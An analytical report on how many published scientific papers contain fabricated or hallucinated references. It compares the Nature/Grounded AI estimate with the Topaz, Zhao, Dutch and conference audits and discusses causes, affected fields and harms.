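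Perhaps for this reason, there seems to be no detailed published criticism of the estimate. The harshest comment on Grounded AI's role is on a website that collects software projects from an online forum. A box headed "AI Analysis" next to Morley's post lists "Grounded AI company promotion disguised as research sharing" among the post's weaknesses. This comment is machine-written and includes no argument about the sample or the count. The same box includes praise for the way the collaboration with *Nature* adds credibility.

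Other writers have mostly repeated the result, with varying care. Badalova and Mayr keep *Nature*'s caution and write that tens of thousands of publications "may contain" invalid references generated by AI. The Slop drops that caution and reports an estimate that tens of thousands of publications contain references "fabricated by large language models". It then describes the 110,000 as papers that may carry "fabricated citations", although the reporters had established only that the cited works did not seem to exist.

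A researcher with the ranked list could settle the largest uncertainty by checking every flagged reference in the next 300 publications. If each publication has ten and each reference takes five minutes to look up, this would take one person 250 hours, or about six weeks.

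## Do other counts agree?

Other counts also show that invented references are multiplying, but they differ on how many papers contain them. Two much larger audits came out in May 2026, a month after *Nature*'s feature. Topaz's team found fabricated references in about 0.22% of the biomedical papers it checked from 2025, roughly a seventh of *Nature*'s 1.6%. Zhao and colleagues estimated in a preprint that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, but this figure counts references, not papers, so it can't be compared directly with the other two. Most of the disagreement seems to come from which references each team could check, and *Nature*'s figure fits the combined evidence better than Topaz's.

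### Topaz: 97 million references in PubMed Central

Topaz's team published its audit as a research letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), it covered 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125,615,773 references. The team could check 97.1 million of these. News reports often call them "verified references", which means only that the software checked them, not that they are genuine.

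According to CIDRAP, the software looked up each reference's identifier in PubMed and Crossref and scored how closely the record's text matched the reference. A series of filters removed mismatches with harmless causes. The software then searched for the works cited in the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as a reference error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else. This procedure can catch fabrications like the thyroid reference, which has a working but unrelated DOI.

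The team flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. (Retraction Watch gave the first number as 4,406, evidently by mistake.) The software's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the flagged references probably cite real works. The team did not estimate recall, so nobody knows what share of fabricated references the software missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its approach on 500 records but that "considerable details about the methods" were missing.

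| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Share of papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.035% | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.36% | 56.9 |

The "12-fold" increase reported in many headlines compares references in 2023 with those in the last quarter of 2025. The share of papers affected rose about sixfold from 2023 to 2025 and tenfold from 2023 to early 2026.

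### Zhao: counting the excess

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from four collections. Three hold preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The fourth was a random 10% of PubMed Central papers, from which they removed preprints, leaving only journal articles.

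Their software searched for titles rather than identifiers, so it could check a reference that had no DOI. Zhao and colleagues set out the stages in their supplement:

1. The software extracted the title of each cited work and dropped references without one, 18.2% of the total.
2. It compared each title with the 20 most similar records in a combined copy of two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted a match if the titles differed by at most three characters, if the longer one began or ended with the shorter, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of their combined length. This stage matched 95.1% of references.
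3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic works, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.
4. The software looked for these in Google Scholar. It accepted a work that had its own record there, or whose title appeared in at least three other records.

The threshold of three in the last stage guards against the Google Scholar entries that Tay found for non-existent works, but a fabricated reference that three papers have copied would still pass. The rules are lenient in other ways too, such as accepting an invented title that differs from a real one by a single short word, or a real title with invented authors.

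To subtract the baseline of real works that remain unmatched, Zhao and colleagues used a regression of the form

U = α + ε(month) + γ(venue) + error,

where U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one. The term γ allows for journals and other venues that the indexes always cover badly, so a shift towards citing obscure journals doesn't look like a rise in hallucination. The term ε is the extra chance that a reference is unmatched in a given month compared with November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This excess is their hallucination rate. Multiplying it by the month's references gives an estimated number:

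| Collection | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central has one of the lowest rates but almost two-thirds of the hallucinated references, because it is so large. SSRN's count of 767 hallucinated references looks small for its rate of 1.91%. Together they imply about 40,000 usable references that month, while SSRN papers contained an average of nearly 400,000 references a month over the whole period. The SSRN data came from Crossref, where many entries may have lacked a title, and the software would have dropped those entries.

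The data end in August, so the figure for the whole of 2025 is partly a forecast. Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential growth curve to each collection's monthly numbers, extended the curves to December and added up the results to get 146,932. The estimate is not accurate to the last few digits, but the total is not unreasonably high, since twelve months at the August level would give about 153,000. Leonie Brüne's commentary on their work, posted on 13 November 2026, still gives 146,932 and cites the preprint of 8 May.

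### Why 146,932 references could be 20,000 papers or 140,000

To convert Zhao's total into a number of papers, we need the average number of hallucinated references per affected paper, because the same total could come from many papers with one each or a few papers with many. The PubMed Central column below assumes about 59,000 papers in August 2025, based on Zhao's estimate for that month and an average of 51 references per paper.

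| Hallucinated references per affected paper | Affected papers in the four collections, 2025 | Share of PubMed Central papers affected, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147,000 | 14% |
| 1.44 (the average in Topaz's audit) | 102,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 49,000 | 5% |
| 7 | 21,000 | 2% |

Topaz's average covers only the references his software could check and caught, so its availability alone is not a good reason to pick the second row. If an affected paper has five fabricated references and only one has an identifier, the audit records one.

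Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The 2-point rise was probably in PubMed Central or bioRxiv, which had the smallest increases in lightly affected papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.018 points.

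A 2-point rise in PubMed Central would match the last row of the table, with about seven hallucinated references per affected paper. That seems too many, given that Zhao and colleagues describe invented references as thinly spread and that 91% of Topaz's affected papers had only one or two. The true rise in PubMed Central may be larger than 2 points, or the paper-level figures may average over a longer period than August. Either way, the evidence suggests that at least about 2% of papers are affected. *Nature*'s 1.6% is a little below that, and Topaz's 0.22% is far below it.

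### Why is Topaz's rate so much lower than *Nature*'s?

Topaz's rate for 2025, one paper in 458, gives about 15,000 affected publications out of 7 million, rather than 110,000. Chance can't explain the gap. At Topaz's rate, Grounded AI's sample of about 4,000 would have contained about nine affected publications, but *Nature*'s reporters confirmed 65.

The difference in subjects probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Topaz studied only biomedicine, while *Nature* covered every subject. If half of *Nature*'s sample was biomedical and had Topaz's rate, the other half would need a rate of 3.0% to bring the average up to 1.6%. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found 295 affected papers out of 17,842 from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, or 1.65%, according to the tally in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026). Most of the 295 were from 2025,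 so the rate for that year alone was higher. Still, it is hard to believe that historians, engineers and chemists together have a higher rate than language-processing researchers, who use language models as much as anyone.

Zhao's rates can also be used to test whether differences between fields explain the gap, because the method was nearly the same for all four collections. The arXiv rate is 1.4 times PubMed Central's, and the SSRN rate is 7 times as high as PubMed Central's. If half of *Nature*'s sample resembled PubMed Central, 30% resembled arXiv and 20% resembled SSRN, its rate would be about 2.3 times PubMed Central's. This figure errs on the high side, since most SSRN papers have not been through a journal's editing. Differences between fields might therefore explain a factor of two, leaving a factor of three or more unexplained.

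The definitions and the manual search explain less of why *Nature*'s count is higher than Topaz's. Both teams counted only works that don't seem to exist. *Nature*'s reporters could also find works by hand that Topaz's four databases lacked, which should have lowered *Nature*'s count.

A better explanation is that Topaz's team did not check 28.5 million references, 23% of the total. Practical Neurology reports that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, while Badalova and Mayr write that either a DOI or a PubMed identifier was enough. Either way, the audit left out the references most likely to be fabricated, because a work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. A fabricated reference could be checked only if a chatbot or a publisher's software had attached another work's identifier to it. In the Deakin experiment, 14 of GPT-4o's 35 fabricated references had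 no working DOI. The proportion may well be higher in published papers, since a copy-editor who finds a dead DOI may delete it.

One reader made this argument in a comment under the Retraction Watch report, calling the 4,046 "almost certainly a massive undercount" and citing a 2025 materials-science article with at least nine references that looked invented. Several listed authors such as "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", and their DOIs did not resolve. The article was outside the audit because PubMed Central does not include the journal, but the same nine references in a medical paper would probably have gone unchecked too. The reader claims to have found more than 300 other suspicious articles by searching reference lists for those two names together, but nobody seems to have confirmed them.

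The comparison with Zhao is stronger evidence because both teams studied PubMed Central, so differences between fields can't explain why their results differ. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central papers gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers. Per paper, Zhao's rate is about 27 times Topaz's rate for the last quarter of 2025.

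Both teams could still be right about the references they examined. Papers in Topaz's audit had about 51 references each, and the software checked 39 of them, leaving 12 unchecked. For Zhao's estimate to hold as well, a little over 1% of the unchecked references would have to be fabricated. That rate is high but believable, because invented works are most likely to end up among the references the software didn't check.

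Topaz's software probably also missed fabrications among the references it did check. It checked 97.1 million, so wrongly flagging even one in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications the team reported. To reach 91% precision, it could wrongly flag only about one in 267,000. Filters that strict almost certainly discard some fabrications, such as an invented title that closely resembles a genuine one. *Nature* didn't need such strict software, because people made the final decisions on only 100 publications.

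Zhao's estimate could be too high instead. If authors increasingly let chatbots translate the titles in their reference lists, more references to real works would become unmatchable after 2022, and the method would count them as hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this in PubMed Central by dropping references to journals that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. The best reason to trust their estimate is the hand check by eight students, who searched for 100 unmatched references. If Topaz's rate were right for all references in PubMed Central, about 95% of Zhao's excess there would be real works, and the students would have found at most about five works that did not exist. That would have been too few to agree with the calculated share, but the students' result did agree with it.

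The figure of 15,000 publications is therefore best read as a minimum. A direct test would be to check whether Topaz's software also flagged the biomedical papers among *Nature*'s 65. The part of the sample from Europe PMC, which overlaps heavily with PubMed Central, should include some papers to compare. If the software missed most of them, and the references it missed had no identifier, the missing identifiers would explain the gap.

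### A Dutch count from July 2026

Journalists at the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and researchers at Utrecht University's Data School have since done their own count, described in *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026). They collected open-access publications from January 2023 to 23 February 2026 with at least one author at a Dutch university, and obtained usable reference lists for 136,471 of them, across all fields.

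The team's software accepted any reference whose DOI existed, without checking whether it led to the cited work. It searched for the remaining titles in Crossref, OpenAlex, Scopus and Google Scholar, then used a language model with web search to look for any still missing. The model's results could be used to accept a reference, but not to classify it as invented. The team examined the rest by hand, but only in articles with at least two untraceable references. They counted a reference as invented if they could not find its title anywhere and its journal, volume and page numbers did not lead to the work either.

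Fewer than one in ten of the references that the team examined by hand were invented. The others included old publications, translated titles, unindexed conference papers and articles listed as "forthcoming". The team also excluded all references in which only the title was wrong, after learning from some authors that many of these were technical faults, such as errors in reference-management software.

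The team confirmed 748 invented references in 208 journal articles, about one article in 550 over the whole period. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the rate rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200, or 0.5%, in early 2026. The rate in Topaz's audit was 0.36%.

The Dutch count supports Topaz's low figure less than it seems to, because the two methods largely catch different fabrications. Topaz's software checked references that had an identifier and looked for a mismatch, whereas the Dutch software accepted every reference with an existing DOI and investigated the others. Of the 35 fabricated references in the Deakin experiment, the 21 with a DOI that led to an unrelated article would have passed the Dutch check, and most of the other 14 would probably have passed Topaz's. If the two counts hardly overlap, they can be added, which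 gives almost 0.9% of articles for early 2026. This sum is very rough because it mixes Dutch research in all fields with biomedicine from everywhere.

The rule requiring two untraceable references also kept the Dutch count down. In Topaz's audit, 246 papers had three or more fabricated references, at least 738 in total. That leaves at most 3,308 for the 2,564 papers with one or two, so at least 1,820 papers, about 65% of those affected, had just one. If the same share of affected Dutch articles had a single fabricated reference and the rule had excluded them all, the real rate would be about 1.4% instead of 0.5%. The rule can't have excluded them all, because an article with one invented reference and one real but untraceable book would still have qualified. Veerbeek also expects the true number to be higher.

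| Count | Papers | Share affected | Main reason it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and Grounded AI | Five publishers, all subjects, 2025 | 1.6% | Nobody checked beyond the top 100 |
| Topaz's team | PubMed Central, 2025 | 0.22% | 23% of references unchecked, strict filters |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, to August 2025 | Probably a rise of 2 points or more | Lenient matching of titles |
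| Veerbeek | Dutch universities, early 2026 | 0.5% | Accepted any existing DOI, skipped articles with one untraceable reference |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing conferences, 2024 and 2025 | 1.65% | Average includes 2024, when few papers were affected |

### When did the rise begin?

The two large audits used different methods but agree closely on when the sharp rise began. In Topaz's audit, the rate stayed flat throughout 2023 and rose sharply from mid-2024, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues find the first increase in 2023 but also date the steepest growth from mid-2024. ChatGPT had been available for about 18 months by then, so the delay between its release and the sharp rise needs explaining.

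Topaz's team suggests that publication times explain the delay. Journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so the team would expect papers written with language models to reach PubMed Central from mid-2024. That timing works only if authors began using chatbots for references in large numbers around the end of 2023, because a paper written with ChatGPT in its first month would have come out by the summer of 2023. Publication times also can't explain the same delay on arXiv, which posts papers without peer review.

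Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when chatbots gained web search and AI research assistants began to produce citations automatically. That fits the dates better. But models invent fewer works when they can search, so these tools could have increased the total only if authors took many more references from them, or if the tools often answered without searching. Researchers may instead have used chatbots to polish their English in 2023 and begun to trust them to find sources a year later. None of the counts can distinguish between these explanations.

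Smaller counts show a later rise. Veerbeek sees it mainly from 2025 onwards, but that count includes only 208 affected articles over more than three years, so a modest increase in 2024 would be hard to see. In computing education, the first confirmed fabrications date from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that invented references at one conference, SIGCSE TS, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

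*Nature*'s estimate covers only 2025, so it can't show a trend, although comparing the first half of the year with the second might have hinted at one. If the share of affected publications grew as fast as in Topaz's audit, the same analysis of papers from early 2026 would have found invalid references in about 2.7% of them, equivalent to nearly 190,000 publications a year.

It is unclear whether the growth has continued since then. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau by August 2025, but in Topaz's audit the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose by only 11% between the last quarter of 2025 and early 2026. This could be the start of a slowdown or just noise, because the early 2026 period covers only seven weeks. The Topaz and Dutch data stop in February 2026, too early to include papers written with the models that rarely invent references.

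## Which papers and authors are most affected?

Computer science and the social sciences have the highest rates of invented references, and small teams with little publishing experience are more affected than other authors. A typical affected paper has one or two invented references among otherwise real ones. The most detailed evidence comes from computer-science conferences, where researchers have checked whole proceedings.

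### Computer-science conferences

Sakai and colleagues covered every 2024 and 2025 paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, and from their workshops. Their software extracted 741,656 references and kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences, because good lists of titles exist for both. It flagged 4,104 references whose titles had no close match in those lists. The three researchers then checked the papers containing them by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each.

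They found such a reference in 20 of 7,236 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and in 275 of 10,606 papers from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. The true shares are probably higher, because the software did not check references to most journals and books. But the count may include some metadata errors, since a reference also qualified if it differed from the closest real paper in at least two details, such as the authors and the venue.

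Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. Their software used no AI and accepted only exact matches, which left about five to ten references per paper to check by hand. They looked for titles that did not exist at the cited location, and found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025. These were in 13 of 353 papers, or 3.7%, and the share ranged from under 2% to nearly 6% by conference. Some of the 38 were real works with reworded titles.

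The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the proceedings were equally large in both years and the true rate had not changed, the probability that all 13 affected papers would fall in 2025 would be 1 in 2¹³, or 1 in 8,192.

Several checks of papers at the AI conference NeurIPS have produced different results. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports that the company found hundreds of hallucinated references, and lists 100 that a human expert verified. It gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. Its table lists 51, but Fortune (2026) and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) use 53. Either number is about 1% of the papers scanned.

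GPTZero's definition is broad. One of the 100 references is to a real paper on testing how well models reason, but it leaves out two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference. That is a metadata error under the definitions used here. Even so, the company's 1% is probably too low, because it published only some of what it found. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two likely hallucinated references, not counting papers with only one.

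| Conferences | Papers checked | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 2.59% |
| Four high-performance computing conferences, 2025 | 353 | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero's published cases | 4,841 | About 1% |
| NeurIPS 2025, Russinovich and colleagues | Not stated | About 5% with two or more |

The table can't be used to rank conferences, because it lists one conference at both 1% and 5%. But *Nature*'s 1.6% for all subjects is consistent with what other researchers find in a field that uses language models heavily.

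### Differences between fields

Zhao and colleagues estimated markedly higher rates in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields. The social-science figure comes from SSRN's working papers and the medical one from published articles, so journal editing may explain part of the gap between them. Comparing computer science with mathematics and physics is fairer because the papers in all three fields came from arXiv, although references in some fields omit the titles that the software needed.

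Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much authors in each arXiv subfield used language models, based on the wording of abstracts. Subfields with more AI-style writing tended to have more hallucinated references (r = 0.441). Differences in AI-style writing statistically account for about a fifth of the variation in hallucinated references between subfields. The true link may be stronger, because both quantities are rough estimates and random error weakens a correlation.

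A correlation between subfields can't show that the authors who used AI are the ones who cited non-existent works, but Zhao and colleagues found the same relationship across individual papers, which makes this likely. Haste could also explain the relationship, since hurried authors may both use chatbots to write and make more mistakes of their own. But some authors were hurried before 2022 too, and the method subtracts the error rate of those years. Haste could explain the rise without AI only if it had increased sharply at the same time, and most in the subfields that took up AI.

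Within EMNLP 2025, Sakai and colleagues found relatively high shares of affected papers in research on AI agents, on making language models more efficient and on languages with little digital text. Several of the areas with high shares were new to the conference that year, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that organisers may struggle to find qualified reviewers for them. The age of the literature may matter as much, because papers on new topics rely on recent work, which language models cite less accurately than older, famous papers.

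### How many fabrications does an affected paper have?

In the PubMed Central audit led by Topaz, 91% of affected papers had one or two fabricated references. Similarly, 47 of the 51 papers in GPTZero's table (92%) have one or two entries, and the other four have 4, 5, 6 and 13. The table omits at least one hallucinated reference, which is mentioned in a comment on another entry for the same paper. In *GhostCite* (2026), which covers AI and computer-security conferences, 544 papers had one invalid reference and 68 had more, with a maximum of nine.

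In the worst cases, most of the references checked do not exist. According to CIDRAP, Topaz's team found a 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal in which 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated. The paper is about ways of connecting the ureters to the bowel. Each fabricated reference fits that narrow topic, lists real urologists as authors and is dated 2023 or 2024. Retraction Watch mentions a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery in which a librarian found that 12 of 14 references did not exist.

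In Topaz's audit, papers with three or more fabricated references made up 9% of the affected papers but contained between 18% and 37% of the fabricated references, depending on how many of the other affected papers had one and how many had two.

Fabricated references also cluster in the same papers far more than they would by chance. If the 4,046 fabrications had been spread at random among almost 2.5 million papers, only about three papers would have had more than one. A paper with one fabricated reference evidently tends to have others, as would happen if an author asked a chatbot for several sources and checked none of them.

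*GhostCite* treats several invalid references in one paper as a possible sign of AI, because a model can invent several in response to one prompt. This is reasonable, and the hand checks by Sakai and colleagues add another reason to take clusters seriously. Only 5% of the papers in which their software had flagged one reference contained an invented reference, compared with 41% of those with three flagged references and all ten of those with nine or more. But a single invented reference is weak evidence of human error, since an author may have asked a chatbot for only one source.

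Zhao and colleagues argue that their data rule out a few bad papers as the explanation, because papers with a small proportion of unmatched references increased much more than papers with a large proportion. That holds for arXiv and PubMed Central. It is less convincing for SSRN, where the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on arXiv. If at least half the references in 2% of papers are invented, those papers alone raise the average share of invented references by at least one percentage point. SSRN's estimated rate in August 2025 was 1.91%, so a small group of papers could account for about half of it.

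SSRN's reference data are patchy, though, so the software may have been able to check only two or three references in some of these papers. One failure would then put a paper in the worst group.

The distribution of invalid references across papers also doesn't show how they are distributed across authors. In these data, one person who publishes ten papers a year with one invented reference in each would look the same as ten careful teams that each made one mistake.

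### Newcomers and small teams

To study authors, Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with control papers from the same field and period. They gave each unmatched reference a probability *p* of being a hallucination and a probability *q* = 1 − *p* of being a real work that the software had failed to find. A reference that the software did match has *p* = *q* = 0. They then fitted the equation

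y = α + γ(category) + δ(time) + βp + θq + error,

where y is a characteristic of the paper, such as how many papers its last author had published by the end of 2022. The coefficient β is the difference between papers that cite hallucinated works and the controls. The θq term separates out authors who merely cite obscure sources.

In many sciences the last author is the senior member of the team. Where references were hallucinated, this person had far fewer earlier papers than the last authors of the controls, and was more likely to have none at all. By 2025, however, these authors' output had grown much faster:

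| Collection | Papers up to 2022, compared with controls | Growth in output by 2025, relative to controls | Implied output in 2025, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 62% fewer | 1.93 times | 27% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 63% fewer | 2.22 times | 17% fewer |
| SSRN | 73% fewer | 3.13 times | 16% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 27% fewer | 1.33 times | 3% fewer |

The last column is the product of the other two. Zhao and colleagues write in one place that the gap "has closed" and in another that it has largely closed, and the second description fits their numbers better.

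They suggest that language models have let inexperienced or sloppy researchers produce more papers. That is plausible, but newcomers' output tends to grow anyway. A doctoral student with no papers in 2022 could easily have three by 2025 without AI, while an established professor is unlikely to triple an already long publication list. The best comparison would be with other newcomers who had equally short records in 2022 and did not cite hallucinated works.

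The difference in experience is easier to explain, because somebody who has read a field's literature for twenty years will often notice an unfamiliar paper attributed to a familiar colleague, and a newcomer won't. The gap may be smaller in PubMed Central because experience protects authors less in medicine, or because journals reject more of the newcomers' weakest papers.

Solo authors and small teams also had substantially higher rates than large teams in the data from Zhao and colleagues. A larger team has more people who might notice a wrong reference, though each may assume that someone else has checked. Another possible explanation is that small teams are more common in the subfields and countries where authors rely most on chatbots.

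### Reviews, publishers and prestigious journals

Topaz's team found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, 57% more than the 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. Topaz told 林 in an interview that the rate is higher because reviews have longer reference lists and because researchers turn to AI most often to summarise a large literature.

The first reason alone could explain the difference, because the rates are per paper. If other papers cite 50 works on average and reviews cite 79, the same risk per reference would produce the whole gap. Many reviews cite more than 79. The 57% difference is therefore poor evidence that review authors are more careless, although readers are still more likely to find an invented reference in a review.

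Topaz's team reports on a website about the audit that one publisher had more than fourteen times the rate of the most selective journals. Topaz declined to give Retraction Watch the rates for individual publishers, saying that raw comparisons would mislead without adjusting for the number and type of papers, but he said the fabrications were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers. *Nature* saw no clear trend between five big publishers. These findings could both be true, because the fourteenfold difference is between extremes, and differences among the five may have been too small for *Nature*'s sample to reveal.

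Somewhat better-regarded journals don't reliably have fewer hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The lowest group had markedly more hallucinated references and the highest group markedly fewer, but in the middle groups the rate varied between 0.11% and 0.24% without a consistent direction.

The pattern is similar at conferences. At ACL 2025, 0.8% of papers in the main programme were affected, compared with 3.8% of workshop papers. The gap was smaller at EMNLP later that year, where the shares were 3.3% and 5.3%. Bienz and colleagues found 13 affected papers at four conferences, five of them at the two highest-ranked. Russinovich and colleagues found likely hallucinated references even in papers that had won awards. Reviewers at such conferences choose papers mainly for their ideas and results, so a good paper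 can be accepted even if nobody has checked its references.

### Careless authors or paper mills?

The clearest sign of a paper mill in Topaz's audit is two authors who appear together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contain 15 fabricated references on gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and biomarkers from gut bacteria, and few surgeons could do original work on all three topics in a year.

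Those 11 papers average 1.4 fabricated references each, the same average as all affected papers in the audit. Topaz has said that many of the papers with one or two fabrications probably reflect honest mistakes. He may well be right, but the number of fabrications per paper can't establish this, because the suspected mill's papers would also look like honest mistakes if viewed individually.

Other patterns favour carelessness over paper mills as the explanation. Mills sell authorship, so they have reason to put several names on each paper, but the rates of hallucinated references are highest among solo authors and small teams. Mills' customers mostly want journal articles and value free preprints much less, yet hallucinated references are at least as common in preprints on arXiv as in PubMed Central, and far more common on SSRN. A mill would also struggle to get papers into NeurIPS, which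 accepted about a quarter of its main-track submissions in 2025.

Some of the NeurIPS references contain placeholders that are hard to explain as deception. One paper credits a work to "Firstname Lastname and Others", another to "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang", and a third lists preprint numbers that end in "XXXX". Anyone trying to pass off fake references as real would have removed these, so the authors almost certainly never read their own reference lists. GPTZero's detector also classed only two of the 51 papers as probably AI-generated and 20 as a mixture of human and AI text. Such detectors are unreliable, but these results give no sign that AI wrote most of the papers from start to finish.

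Careless authors can also cite an invented reference without using a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a non-existent ACL paper on tricking language models, and more than one real paper cites it.

Carelessness does not explain every case outside the mills, however. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose their use of AI, and none of the papers acknowledged using it to generate references. One paper contained a link tagged as coming from ChatGPT, although its authors had admitted only to using AI for grammar. Another cited a work that existed only on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. Somebody had uploaded it, with empty figures, on the day conference submissions closed. This could be a coincidence, but it looks like an attempt to give a fake reference something to point to.

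Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, is more pessimistic than Topaz. He told Naddaf and Quill that some authors can document an innocent cause, such as a translation tool, but that hallucinated references more often reflect broader problems with a paper's content. His team presumably sees the cases that people thought were worth reporting, which are likely to be worse than average.

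Carelessness is therefore probably the main explanation at conferences and on preprint servers. In open-access medical journals, where Topaz sees the highest concentrations, paper mills could account for a large share. Practical Neurology reports that Topaz's team could not determine the cause from its data. Topaz told 林 that the causes reinforce one another, because a journal that doesn't check references will publish a paper mill's invented references as readily as a hurried author's mistakes.

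## What harm do fabricated references do?

A reader who looks up an invented reference loses time and can't check the claim, whether the reference came from a paper mill or a hurried author. If later authors copy the reference, the invented work starts to look real. The most serious worry is that invented studies will affect medical treatment, but the evidence for that is indirect. Citing a real work for a claim it doesn't contain is a much more common problem than inventing a reference.

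### What the reader loses

A reader who opens a real reference may find that the study was tiny or used a poor method, and trust the claim less, but an invented reference leaves them no study to judge. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, the *Lancet* letter on the PubMed Central audit, mainly object that readers, reviewers and policy makers cannot evaluate evidence that does not exist, even if the claim is true.

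Confirming that a work doesn't exist is also slow, because a failed search may only mean that the work is hard to find. The *GhostCite* team needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 references that its software had flagged. That is about an hour per reference if they worked on it full-time, and probably less because they likely had other work. More than half of the references cited real works.

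Fabricated references also burden librarians. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that chatbots send people looking for journals and archives that don't exist. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told the magazine that ChatGPT generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions her library receives by email. Some are about invented historical documents, which are harder to rule out than articles because there is no journal volume to check.

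Still, the total time lost is modest. If one reader spent ten minutes on each of the 146,932 hallucinated references that Zhao's team estimated for 2025, that would take about 24,500 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. Fabricated references do more harm when nobody checks them.

### How an invented work comes to look real

Many authors cite works without checking them. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of those who used AI tools, 17.3% cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Most respondents (72.6%) took their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, so a mistake in its entries can reach many papers.

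Examples of copied citation errors are easy to find. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cite a paper on a method called AugMix under the same wrong title, which probably comes from the citation button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. Sakai and colleagues found hundreds of later citations that give the same wrong arXiv number for another work. These cases show how errors spread, but both cited works exist.

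*Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), by the education researcher Ben Williamson, describes a clearer case of an invented work spreading. A manuscript submitted to a journal he edits cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper he never wrote. When he searched for it, he found the same title credited to him and Nelli Piattoeva in *Education and Information Technologies*, with a volume and page numbers. Piattoeva has co-written other work with him. According to Tay, the invented work had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

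Copying may not explain all 43. The version in the manuscript had different authors and a different journal from the one Williamson found online, and a copied reference would normally keep those details. A paper summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* argues that language models assemble this reference repeatedly from the same predictable names and keywords. Andrew Heiss of Georgia State University told Rolling Stone that when he searched for invented sources, he found dozens of published articles relying on slight variations of them. Topaz's test of 26 models showed that most fabrications appear only once, but models may repeatedly invent the same reference when a few authors dominate a topic.

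Once several papers cite an invented work, Google Scholar may list it. A conscientious author who looks up the reference will then find an entry for it and may check no further. Zhao and colleagues looked for works that Google Scholar already lists as references in other papers but that have no link to any real publication. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections.

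Even experts can't always tell whether a reference is fabricated. A 2024 security paper cites a 2018 article on detecting hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a computer chip. *GhostCite* found the article only in Google Scholar's citation records, and its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. But because a consistent group of researchers cites the article, *GhostCite* suggests it could be an internal or restricted paper.

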